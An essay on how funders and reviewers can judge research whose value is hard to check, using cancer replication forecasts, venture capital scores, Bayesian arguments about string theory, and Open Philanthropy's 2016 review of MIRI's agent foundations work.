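Wiles's success is weak evidence for backing talented people who ignore their colleagues' pessimism, because we mostly hear about the ones who succeed (*survivorship bias*). Suppose 1,000 mathematicians each spend years on a problem that others consider hopeless, and each has a 2 percent chance of solving it. About 20 will succeed, and people will write books about some of them, but readers of those books won't learn about the 980 or so who failed.

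A string of successes can also come from luck. Suppose that 1,000 people with no special insight each make five predictions, with a 20 percent chance of being right each time. About seven of them will get at least four right. If an overseer ranks potential advisers by their records, those seven will be near the top of the list.

The remedy is to write down everyone's predictions before the results are known and then count all of them.

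### Cancer researchers' forecasts

Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 experts and 58 trainees to predict results from a project that was repeating prominent cancer experiments. For each of the experiments on tumours in mice, participants gave the probability that the repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and the probability that the effect would be at least as large as the original.

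The forecasts averaged 75 percent for significance and 50 percent for size. Results were available for five of the six experiments, and none succeeded by either measure. If each repeat had an independent 75 percent chance of reaching significance, the chance of five failures would have been about one in a thousand.

The team graded the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and somebody who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The experts averaged 0.40, and only 21 percent of them beat 0.25. More confident forecasters did worse. Experts also seemed to do slightly worse on studies close to their own work, though that difference could be due to chance. Experts with more influential publication records did somewhat better.

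Kimmelman said in Spokane Public Radio's *Scientists Are Not So Hot at Predicting Which Cancer Studies Will Succeed* (2017) that he wanted a way to tell which investments will pay off. This study could not test whether experts can do that, because every experiment had the same outcome. A forecaster who always predicted failure would have scored perfectly without knowing any biology. The better-published scientists may just have been more pessimistic.

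Other reasons for caution are that only about 6 percent of the invited experts took part and that critics argued some of the repeats were flawed. Two repeats found effects that were too small to be significant alone but still pointed to a real effect when combined with the original data. Benjamin and colleagues also cite mixed results from other fields. Economists' forecasts matched replication results fairly well in one study, but psychologists' forecasts did not in another.

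The project eventually repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*). It gave good reason to think that many promising findings are unreliable. But Kane and Kimmelman (2021) point out in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* that nobody knows how often cancer researchers are right to drop an idea. The project provided little evidence about this because 136 of the 158 effects it tested had been positive in the original papers.

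### Venture investors' scores

Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies and usually learn their returns within several years. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, obtained records from a successful firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. Its partners had scored each company when they first invested. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, so the scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in returns. The NIH's percentile scores accounted for a similarly small share of the variation in citations.

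About 60 percent of the firm's investments lost money, while 10 percent returned more than five times their cost. The scores of the big winners looked no different from those of the failures. As with the NIH grants, though, the study covered only companies the firm had funded.

Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, avoided this problem by following more than 8,000 companies that approached one investor in the American Midwest or came to its attention. The investor analysed 366 of them in detail and backed 114. Of those it backed, 32 percent went on to raise more than $10 million in venture funding, compared with 15 percent of those it analysed and turned down and about 10 percent of all the companies it considered. The investor's choices were therefore informative, though its own money and reputation may have helped the companies it chose.

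The investor's scores for a company's founding team predicted whether the company would raise its first $1 million, but not whether it would raise $10 million or survive. The scores for its product and market predicted those later outcomes better. One explanation is that the founders also impressed other investors. Early fundraising would then have seemed to confirm the investor's judgement of the team, even though it mostly showed that investors like the same kind of people.

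Bessemer Venture Partners publishes an "anti-portfolio" of successful companies it turned down, including Google. This is unusually honest, but the list leaves out the bad companies that Bessemer was right to reject, so readers can't tell from it how good the firm's judgement is.

Kerr and colleagues think that investors cope with their poor foresight by paying for tests. In their example, a project costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. If a test comes out positive 10 percent of the time, and a positive result raises the chance of success to 10 percent, the project is then worth $890 on average after costs, so the test is worth up to $89. That test is powerful, with a likelihood ratio of 11, but a test with a ratio of only 2, like the first corrosion model, would still be worth about $27. An overseer can gain from weak evidence if the prize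 is large enough and stopping is easy.

### Reading one person's record

Some people seem to have better judgement than others. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf tracked individual investors as they moved between firms in *Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?* and found evidence of repeatable skill. But identifying a skilled person takes many predictions. Suppose one expert in ten is skilled and gets 70 percent of yes-or-no calls right, while the rest get 50 percent right. An expert who gets 14 out of 20 right has only a 37 percent chance of being one of the skilled ones. With 28 out of 40, the chance rises to 75 percent.

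These numbers assume that guessing is right half the time. But if nine out of ten projects fail, a reviewer who rejects everything will be right 90 percent of the time. An overseer should therefore compare an expert's record with how a simple rule would have done on the same cases, and give more credit for correctly picking a rare success than for predicting another failure.

The past predictions also have to resemble the present one. If an expert has correctly predicted whether forty experiments would replicate, that is some reason to trust their prediction about the next one. It is much weaker evidence that they can predict which research programme will succeed in twenty years, and few reviewers ever make enough of these long-range predictions to build up a record. String theorists sometimes appeal to the record of a whole research tradition instead, but it is even harder to agree on what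 counts as a separate prediction in a tradition's record.

In 1986 Wiles had a short but impressive record. Two years earlier he and Barry Mazur had published a proof of a central conjecture in Iwasawa theory. The problem was very hard, and the proof used some of the methods he would need for modularity. This was a good reason to back him over a mathematician with no such success, especially since he needed little more than a salary and time, but it was not enough to conclude that he would probably succeed.

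## String theory: arguments for a theory that has not been tested

Number theorists could at least check Wiles's proof once it was finished. Many string theorists trust their theory even though it is still unfinished and untested after about forty years of work.

Physicists describe gravity with general relativity, and the other three known forces (electromagnetism and the strong and weak nuclear forces) with quantum theory. When they try to treat gravity like the other forces, their calculations produce infinities they cannot remove. String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. Different vibrations appear as different particles, including one that would carry gravity, so the theory might cover all four forces. Cabrera explains in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that the theory needs ten dimensions of space and time,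 six of which must be curled up too small to see. A direct test would require energies several orders of magnitude higher than any accelerator can reach. The theory also seems to allow about $10^{500}$ ways of curling up the extra dimensions, and nobody knows which of them matches our universe. Theorists once hoped to calculate the masses of the known particles from string theory, but they have not managed to.

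### Dawid's three arguments

Richard Dawid, a physicist turned philosopher, asked whether so much trust in string theory could be reasonable without a test. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017) gives three arguments that it could. Since nobody has observed a string, the arguments start from observations about how research has gone.

The *no-alternatives argument* is that physicists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one. They reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. Theorists proposed it in 1964 and experimenters confirmed it only in 2012, but Hartmann (2016), in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, says there was little doubt about it in the meantime. However, physicists trusted the general mechanism, not any particular version of it.

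The second argument is that string theory explains more than its inventors intended. They proposed it in the late 1960s as a theory of the strong force, and it failed at that. Physicists then realised that it implied a particle with the properties of the graviton, the hypothetical carrier of gravity. Later they used it to explain the laws governing the entropy of black holes.

The third, the *meta-inductive argument*, appeals to the track record of earlier theories in particle physics. Those that had no known rival and explained more than expected went on to pass experimental tests. Huggett (2014), reviewing Dawid's book *String Theory and the Scientific Method*, mentions the theory that unites electromagnetism with the weak force, which experiments at CERN confirmed in the 1970s and 1980s.

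All three arguments depend on the claim that only a few theories could work. If that is true, physicists who look for a rival to their theory will probably not find one. If there are fewer possible theories than problems, each theory will have to solve several problems. And if physicists in a field usually have few possible theories to choose from, the ones they develop will often be right.

Dawid accepts that each argument is weak alone. For example, physicists may have found no rival to string theory because they are not clever enough. A good track record makes that less likely, because physicists who were not clever enough would not keep producing successful theories. He also argues only that string theory is *viable*, which is a weaker claim than that it is true. A theory is viable, in his sense, if its predictions agree with all the data that anyone could collect within some range, such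 as up to a certain energy.

### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, turned the first argument into a theorem. Let $T$ be the statement that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, and $F$ the statement that scientists have found no alternative. Let $Y$ be the number of alternatives that exist. Finally, let $D$ be the difficulty of the problem for the people searching, which depends on their skill and resources as well as on the problem. Write

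$$y_k=P(Y=k),\quad d_j=P(D=j),\quad t_k=P(T\mid Y=k),\quad f_{kj}=P(F\mid Y=k,D=j)$$

The theorem needs five assumptions:

1. For someone who already knows how many alternatives exist, learning $F$ does not change the probability of $T$.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. More alternatives never make $F$ more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
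4. More alternatives never make $T$ more likely.
5. There are at least two numbers of alternatives, both with a probability above zero, for which the smaller number makes $T$ strictly more likely and also, at some possible level of difficulty, makes $F$ strictly more likely.

From these it follows that

$$P(T,F)-P(T)\,P(F)=\frac12\sum_{i,k}\sum_j d_j\,y_i\,y_k\,(t_i-t_k)(f_{ij}-f_{kj})>0$$

Each term compares two possible numbers of alternatives, $i$ and $k$. $T$ and $F$ are each at least as probable given the smaller number, so the two differences in brackets never have opposite signs, and no term is negative. The fifth assumption makes at least one term positive. Therefore $P(T\mid F)$ is greater than $P(T)$, so failing to find an alternative should raise belief in the theory.

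The result still holds for people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives but are not certain. It fails for anyone already certain of the exact number, because they can learn nothing about it from the search. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on “The no alternatives argument”*, proved a version without the second assumption. Van Basshuysen (2015) objects that the proof cannot convince an empiricist who does not already accept this kind of support. The fourth and fifth assumptions, which link the number of alternatives to the theory's chances, do already contain much of the conclusion.

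### How much belief should rise

The theorem gives no amount, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that a theory has few rivals with probability 0.3 and many with probability 0.7. It is adequate with probability 0.5 if rivals are few and 0.05 if they are many. Before any search, the probability that it is adequate is

$$0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.05=0.185$$

Searchers find no rival with probability 0.8 if there are few and 0.4 if there are many. After they have found none, the probability that rivals are few is

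$$\frac{0.3\times0.8}{0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.4}\approx0.46$$

and belief in the theory rises to $0.46\times0.5+0.54\times0.05\approx0.26$. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, a little worse than the 2 that the canister funder got from its first corrosion model. Even proof that rivals are few would only raise belief to 0.5, because a theory can have few rivals and still be wrong.

The gain depends on whether the searchers would have found a rival if there had been many:

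| Searchers | Chance of finding none if rivals are few | Chance of finding none if rivals are many | Belief after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well placed | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| As in the example | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Poorly placed | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a rival is also evidence that the problem is too hard for present-day science, and that it may support this explanation more than it supports the theory. Suppose there is an even chance that the problem is too hard. If it is, searchers fail to find a rival with probability 0.9 when rivals are few and 0.7 when they are many. If the problem is manageable, the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. These average to the same 0.8 and 0.4 as before, so a failed search still raises belief in the theory from 0.185 to 0.26, but it raises belief that the problem is too hard from 0.50 to 0.73.

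The physicists who looked for alternatives to string theory may not have been well placed to find them. For many years string theorists wrote most of the field's most-cited papers, according to a passage from Dawid's book that Cabrera quotes. The physicist Lee Smolin, a leading critic of string theory, blames groupthink and career pressure for the shortage of alternatives. This can happen without bad motives. If most jobs and grants go to people who work on string theory, few physicists are left to look for rivals, and they will probably find none whether or not rivals exist. A funder could then mistake a lack of rivals that its own grants helped cause for evidence in favor of string theory.

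Philosophers also disagree about whether realistic starting beliefs allow a worthwhile gain in confidence. Menon argued in 2019 that a significant gain requires implausibly fine-tuned starting beliefs, according to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023). The example illustrates the problem, since confidence in the theory rises only from 0.055 to 0.059 for someone who starts out 1 percent sure that there are few rivals, and barely changes for someone who starts out 99 percent sure. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary beliefs are plausible in a successful research field. If so, the no-alternatives argument depends heavily on the field's track record.

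### Two meanings of "confirmed"

The physicist Carlo Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, a competing approach that applies quantum theory to gravity without trying to unify all the forces. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, agrees that physicists have always used untested arguments to choose what to work on, but objects to calling this confirmation. In Bayesian terms, seeing one Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus "confirms" that most Londoners are Chinese, because it makes the claim very slightly more probable. But most people, including most physicists, take a confirmed theory to be one they can rely on. Rovelli says that physicists' early appraisals cannot make a theory reliable in this sense, because people easily find many arguments for what they already believe. He says that only experiments can provide the validation this requires.

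Dawid concedes most of this. He writes that no theory in any field has been conclusively established without empirical evidence, and he does not expect that to change in physics. He still thinks his three arguments together can make a theory fairly probable, even for people who started out doubtful.

Dawid also has a good reply to anyone who gives such arguments no weight. In the late 1990s two groups measured the light of distant exploding stars and found a pattern suggesting that the universe's expansion is speeding up. The data were clear, but physicists spent several years ruling out other explanations before most accepted that the expansion was speeding up. In a letter printed in Inference's *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), Dawid points out that they also had to judge that nobody had overlooked another explanation, which is the same reasoning that string theorists use. He is right,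 but astronomers could keep collecting data that would count against particular rivals, while string theorists have to rely almost entirely on the judgement that no rival has been overlooked.

Rovelli also objects that every claim to have no alternative depends on assumptions. Supporters of loop quantum gravity say that their theory has no alternative either, given their own assumptions. According to Cabrera, Dawid answers that loop quantum gravity is not a real alternative to string theory because it does not try to unify all the forces. But the two camps disagree about whether a theory of quantum gravity has to do that. Hartmann, who helped prove the theorem, says that the argument is convincing only if people agree on which data a theory must explain and which constraints it must satisfy. An overseer can therefore ask physicists how many rivals would remain if they dropped one of their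 constraints.

### What belongs in the track record

Dawid's case relies heavily on the track-record argument, because he uses it to support the other two. One danger is counting the same evidence twice. String theory builds on quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics, and physicists already give string theory credit for keeping what worked in quantum field theory. If they also cite the success of quantum field theory as a separate reason to trust string theory, that may add very little.

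String theory may also be too different from its predecessors for their record to apply. Huggett asks whether current string theory, with its newer methods, still belongs to the tradition in the sense the argument requires. He also notes that string theorists had become less confident over the previous ten years, although nothing had happened to discredit the tradition's methods. That decline is hard to explain if their confidence came from the track record.

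Many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find *supersymmetric* particles, heavier partners of the known ones. It had found none by 2016, and Rovelli argues that this should dramatically lower belief in string theory. How far belief should fall depends on how firmly string theory predicted that the particles would be within the collider's reach. Suppose the probability that string theory is right starts at 0.26, and the collider would find the particles with probability 0.3 if the theory is wrong. If it would find them with probability 0.9 when the theory is right, finding none cuts belief to 0.05. If that probability is only 0.5, because the partners could easily be too heavy to detect, belief falls to 0.20. Supporters can reasonably choose 0.5, but they would then have had to claim less credit for the theory if the collider had found the particles.

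The missing particles also count against the practice of trusting theories before anyone has tested them. Dawid writes in his letter that refuting such a theory should reduce trust in the method used to support it. His supporters could reply that supersymmetry at these energies never had a strong no-alternatives argument, since physicists knew of other ways to solve the same problems. This may be right, but such differences are easy to find once a theory has failed. The reply would be more convincing if somebody had written down beforehand which theories had a strong no-alternatives argument.

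The nineteenth-century ether is an older and more troubling case because it seems to satisfy all three of Dawid's arguments, yet physicists later abandoned it. They thought that light waves must travel through a medium, as sound travels through air, and could hardly imagine a wave without one. Wave theories of this kind had already worked for sound and water. The ether also proved unexpectedly useful when James Clerk Maxwell used it to explain electric and magnetic forces. But in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it, and in 1905 Einstein's special relativity made it unnecessary.

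Dawid could answer that he claims only that a theory's predictions will be correct, and that physicists still use Maxwell's equations. He and his colleagues also count theories that make identical predictions as one theory. By that rule, the final version of Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory is the same theory as special relativity. This defence works for the equations, but physicists had also wrongly expected to detect the ether. They had found no alternative because nearly all of them assumed that a wave needs a medium, and adding more physicists who shared that assumption would not have helped.

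### Reasons to work on a theory

Cabrera thinks that both sides have confused believing a theory with pursuing it. He accepts the no-alternatives theorem but doubts that Dawid's arguments can justify believing string theory, and he thinks they make more sense as reasons to work on it. If a theory is the only serious candidate for explaining something, it makes sense to develop it despite its problems. A rival or two hardly weakens this reason, because physicists can pursue several theories at once. He treats the track record as an argument from analogy, which scientists often use to decide what to explore, as when Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system.

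Explanatory power is the clearest example of a reason to prefer a theory even when it is less likely to be true. On the usual simplified account, Newton's theory of gravity implies both Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, so it cannot be more probable than those laws taken together. Scientists still prefer it because it explains much more. On this view, string theory's wide reach is a reason to develop it, even though a theory that claims more is less likely to be right.

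Dawid had already rejected this way out. He says purely strategic reasons often conflict, since it can be efficient either to finish an existing theory or to start afresh, and that they tend to matter only when the options look about equally promising. In his view, the best reason to spend years on a theory is that it is probably viable. He also thinks a well-founded probability is worth having for its own sake because fundamental physics aims at knowledge, just as it is worth knowing that a comet probably killed the dinosaurs.

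Cabrera's best counterexamples are theories that scientists were right to pursue even though they knew the theories were false. Philosophers often cite Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, which is usually described as inconsistent.

A funder who agrees with Cabrera may still need some idea of the theory's chances, to compare it with other uses of the money. A rise from 0.185 to 0.26 would rarely change a decision about a few theorists' salaries, but it might matter for an experiment costing billions. According to Dawid in *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, string theorists now mostly defend their work as worth pursuing. He thinks the case for the theory's viability is no weaker than it was 25 years ago.

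### What the criteria would tell a funder

Laudan's rule of pursuing the theory that solves problems fastest would have favoured string theory in its most productive years, but Dawid acknowledges in the same essay that conspicuous progress has slowed considerably over the past two decades. A funder following Laudan would therefore move money towards any rival that was making faster progress. But it is hard to decide which problems to count. One of string theory's most celebrated successes, in 1984, was to remove inconsistencies in string theory itself. A funder that rewards every solved problem equally encourages researchers to pick problems they know they can solve.

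Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, had a stricter test. He called a research programme progressive if it keeps predicting new facts with some success, and degenerating if it does not. String theory does badly on this test. Rovelli lists several predictions by string theorists that proved wrong, including changes in the law of gravity at distances below a millimetre and black holes at CERN. But no rival theory of quantum gravity has passed a test of its distinctive predictions either, so a funder could not use this criterion to choose between them. Lakatos also thought that scientists could reasonably stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtook it, and even afterwards. A funder could therefore use his test to recognise that a programme is in trouble, but not to decide when to stop funding it.

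Duerr and Fischer propose a "virtue-economic" account, in which an idea's benefits are the theoretical virtues it can reasonably be expected to show if people develop it, such as explanatory power, coherence and agreement with data. Knowledgeable judges weigh these benefits against the drawbacks, usually without a formula. Their weights must be consistent with their verdicts on other cases, particularly well-understood ones. For example, a panel could not praise string theory for its unifying power, ignore its lack of tests, and then reject loop quantum gravity because nobody had tested it. This consistency requirement is useful, but most people who know string theory well enough to judge its prospects have built their careers on it.

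DiMarco and Khalifa (2022), in *Sins of inquiry*, judge research by how well it follows the norms for asking and answering questions, and use grant review as one of their examples. A funder taking this approach could ask string theorists what question the next grant would answer and how anyone would recognise a bad answer. Their replies are easier to judge than whether the theory is right, and the same test works equally well for rival theories.

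A funder can also make the no-alternatives argument more informative by paying people to look for alternatives. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) defends deliberately developing competing theories, and argues that doing so strengthens the support a theory gets from explaining something unexpected. Paying for a search would also help with the problem in the worked example. Poorly placed searchers will report no rival 88 percent of the time, and that report will raise belief only from 0.185 to 0.20. Well-placed searchers will find a rival 69 percent of the time, lowering belief to 0.09, and if they find none, belief will rise to 0.40.

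## Open Philanthropy and MIRI: a funder reviews work it could not judge

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, had to assess a research programme that hardly anyone outside it had studied. The programme belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wanted to keep smarter-than-human AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Most of MIRI's results were theorems. Specialists could check the proofs, but nobody could check whether the theorems would help make such systems safe, because the systems did not exist yet.

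### What MIRI was trying to do

MIRI believed that developers would probably fail to make advanced AI safe unless they understood, in principle, how it reasons and makes decisions. In 2013 it took up its *agent foundations* agenda, looking for that understanding in simplified mathematical settings.

One problem on the agenda was *logical uncertainty*. Ordinary probability theory gives the statement that the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of pi is 7 a probability of either 0 or 1, because the definition of pi fixes the answer. Someone who cannot finish the calculation would more sensibly say about 1 in 10. MIRI wanted a general theory of such estimates that also keeps them consistent with logic, so that the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1.

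Another problem was how a program could check that a new version of itself is safe to install. The program would need to reason about proofs in a system much like its own, and Gödel's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016), Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, explains that logic was the best available tool for describing what a program will do. He did not expect anyone to build practical AI out of theorem provers, but he hoped the theory would become useful to AI designers in the way probability theory already is.

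Few people could assess this work. It did not fit into any one academic field, and MIRI had little contact with universities. Most logicians and computer scientists who could check the proofs had never thought much about the dangers of advanced AI. Paul Christiano was one of the few people who had thought about those dangers and could check the proofs, but he had collaborated with MIRI.

### The review

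Open Philanthropy began by asking MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results. MIRI sent five from the previous 18 months:

- a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that let a proof checker called HOL reason about proofs in a copy of itself, to a limited depth
- "Inductive Coherence", a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements while respecting the logical relations between them
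- "Asymptotic Convergence", a method for predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive after longer and longer delays
- an unfinished draft by Vanessa Kosoy on estimating the answers to problems that are too expensive to solve exactly
- an unpublished result called logical induction

At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured newer staff. The funder wanted to know what additional researchers would contribute if it paid for them, and to avoid papers that Christiano had worked on.

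Christiano was one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, along with Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of the four reviewed each written work in detail. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and one graduate student to review the written works anonymously. No outside reviewer assessed logical induction, which MIRI had not written up and wanted to keep confidential for the time being. MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, and both wrote reviews.

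Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda mattered, and talked to its staff many times. Finally, Dewey and two colleagues met with the advisers for a full day.

Open Philanthropy considered two questions separately. One was whether solving MIRI's problems would reduce the risk from advanced AI. The advisers generally doubted that solving them would be crucial, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if somebody built transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential compared with other research it might fund, but called this conclusion "particularly tentative".

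The other question was how much progress MIRI had made on its own problems. Reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the five results together to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would have produced substantially more. The comparison covers only those results and judges them by ordinary academic standards, which are a weak guide to how close anyone is to safe AI.

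### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows why the two questions needed separate answers. The outside reviewer of the HOL paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This adviser expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and rarely on proofs, and so thought the problem the paper addressed would probably never arise.

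Even experts in established fields often disagree about grant proposals, and these reviewers disagreed about basic facts. One said that a competent graduate student could derive the main results of "Asymptotic Convergence" in a day or two. The other thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher would need a couple of weeks to derive them, and a month or two to write a correct proof. The first reviewer knew of no other paper on unbounded delays, while the second cited earlier theorems that allowed for them.

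Several reviewers admitted the limits of their own judgement. One adviser saw little value in "Inductive Coherence" but wrote that they had very possibly misunderstood it. An outside professor was unimpressed by two or three other MIRI papers as well, but had not read them carefully and said to take this opinion with "a huge grain of salt".

### The predicted bad reviews

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict their results. According to the grant write-up, MIRI expected that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work with its staff.

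Suppose the funder starts with a probability of 0.30 that MIRI has made substantial progress, and that reviewers will be unimpressed with probability 0.85 whether or not it has. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so bad reviews leave the funder's probability at 0.30. If MIRI's prediction is exactly right, the review provides no evidence about progress.

But good reviews would also have given the funder no evidence, since their probability is 0.15 in either case. MIRI could not consistently dismiss the reviewers' criticism on these grounds and count their praise as evidence.

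A milder version of the prediction is more plausible. Suppose reviewers are unimpressed with probability 0.80 if MIRI has made substantial progress and 0.95 if it has not. Bad reviews lower the funder's probability only from 0.30 to 0.27, but good reviews raise it to 0.63. On these numbers the review was worth doing, mainly because the funder would have learned a lot from good reviews.

MIRI may have been right that outsiders needed more background. But a group that had made no progress could also have predicted bad reviews if it knew how its earlier papers had fared. Soares based some of his forecasts on reviews that MIRI had already received from an AI conference. A group might also predict bad reviews to protect itself from their consequences. Since both good and bad research groups have reasons to make this prediction, a funder learns very little about the research from it, even if it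 comes true.

MIRI does deserve credit for writing its forecasts down in advance, unlike Biogen, which explained away its failed Alzheimer's trial after seeing the results. This table compares Soares's forecasts for the outside reviews with the overall verdicts:

| Work | Forecast chance of a "good" outside review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| HOL paper | 10% | Technically impressive |
| Kosoy's draft | 25% | Very mixed |
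| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Competent but not very significant |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | Minor, with gaps in the proof |

Soares's forecasts add up to 0.63, so he expected fewer than one of the four works to get a good review. One clearly did, but it was not the one he had thought most likely to. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. A reviewer found serious problems in the proof but thought they were fixable, and MIRI then published clarifications.

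The likelihood ratio requires separate forecasts for the case in which MIRI had made progress and the case in which it had not, and the emails Soares published do not include them. He gave the advisers a 45 percent chance of rating "Inductive Coherence" as good progress on MIRI's own terms, and a 50 percent chance of rating the HOL paper that way. So he expected the advisers to be much more impressed than the outside reviewers.

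Open Philanthropy had invited MIRI to suggest a better way to tell whether MIRI had made progress. Soares's published reply contains no alternative test, and Open Philanthropy did not see a compelling one either.

### MIRI's objections

MIRI (2016) accepted that the reviews were generally negative and called the criticisms reasonable. Soares agreed with nearly everything in the review that said a student could derive the results of "Asymptotic Convergence" in a day or two. A lack of background among the reviewers therefore can't explain all the criticism.

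His main objection was that the reviewers had judged two papers separately when their value lay in combining them. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to respect logical relations and "Asymptotic Convergence" a way to learn from patterns, but the simple methods for each seemed incompatible. MIRI arrived at logical induction by trying to reconcile them. This is a good reason to think the reviewers underestimated MIRI's progress, but it is hardly evidence about whether logical induction would make AI safer.

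The choice of papers may also have hurt MIRI. Soares thought another recent paper, on how agents can learn to predict one another, had at least a 40 percent chance of impressing outside reviewers. MIRI offered it, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it didn't meet other criteria for the review.

MIRI's senior researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had written down a more basic objection before the reviews. He argued that progress in AI safety mostly means stating problems clearly, and that useful solutions will have such simple cores that a reviewer will think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He saw a difficult proof as more likely a sign that researchers are still confused. If he is right, Open Philanthropy should not have given much weight to how hard the results were to derive. But many simple ideas are worthless, and Yudkowsky did not explain how an outsider could recognise the valuable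 ones.

Soares believed much of the disagreement about relevance came from disagreement on two other questions. Compared with the advisers, he thought it would be much harder to make advanced AI safe without a principled theory of its reasoning, and easier for basic research to change what kind of AI people build first. Reviewers could not settle either question by checking the proofs.

### Dewey's doubts

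In 2017 Dewey published his reasons for remaining doubtful about this research. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that mistakes in the design of advanced AI could be catastrophic. But despite his conversations with MIRI, he had not managed to write down a detailed argument for its agenda that persuaded him, so he instead assessed a simpler argument about the value of fundamental understanding.

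Dewey thought there was about a 20 percent chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build safe AI if they did little other safety research. He kept the estimate low for two main reasons. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to fix or explain a problem in a real AI system. The work also had few strong supporters among AI researchers, even among those who took the risks seriously and liked some of MIRI's other ideas.

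He then lowered his estimate to about 10 percent because he thought it was more promising to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. If that worked, he thought MIRI's theory would add little.

Dewey gave a good argument against judging the work by its lack of supporters. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of rational choice, was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up. He thought poor communication and social barriers explained their lack of interest, and the same could be true of AI researchers. But a few specialists had studied the decision theory work closely and thought well of it, and he had no comparable group to rely on for agent foundations.

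Soares accepted part of the blame for the disagreement. He said Dewey had kept asking which specific failures would occur if designers did not understand logical uncertainty, and that he himself should have explained earlier that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Halfway through the review, a draft by Dewey revealed many misunderstandings between them. Even 100 hours may therefore have been too few for Dewey to understand MIRI's case, or the case may have been too vague for anyone to understand fully.

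Dewey said he would take this kind of theory's chances more seriously if someone used it to predict, explain or fix a fault in a working AI system. A research programme with no practical future would probably fail that test, so passing it would be much better evidence than another correct theorem.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid anything

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Because of the reviews, it instead gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It thought it could have justified any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that would accurately signal its attitude.

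One reason to fund the work was that the reviewers might be wrong. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, was also the most optimistic, and he may have understood something the others had missed. But people who see promise in a subject also tend to stay with it longer, so his optimism was weaker evidence than it looked. Another reason was that if the work turned out to be valuable, few other funders were likely to support it.

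Other reasons had little to do with the reviewed papers. MIRI had written about the problem of giving AI the right goals as early as 2001, when few others did, and the advisers and staff thought this deserved some reward. It brought new people and unusual ideas into the field. Some of its researchers had just started an agenda that was closer to mainstream machine learning and might go better. Its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy wanted to compensate them.

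In Laudan's terms, Open Philanthropy judged the work worth pursuing without accepting MIRI's claims about it. The work could be worth pursuing even at Dewey's 10 percent, because success could be extremely valuable and $500,000 was a modest price. He wanted enough of this research to continue for people to find out if it was more important than it seemed, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

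### One enthusiastic reviewer

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The yearly amount, $1.25 million, was about half of MIRI's budget and close to what Open Philanthropy had decided against giving in 2016.

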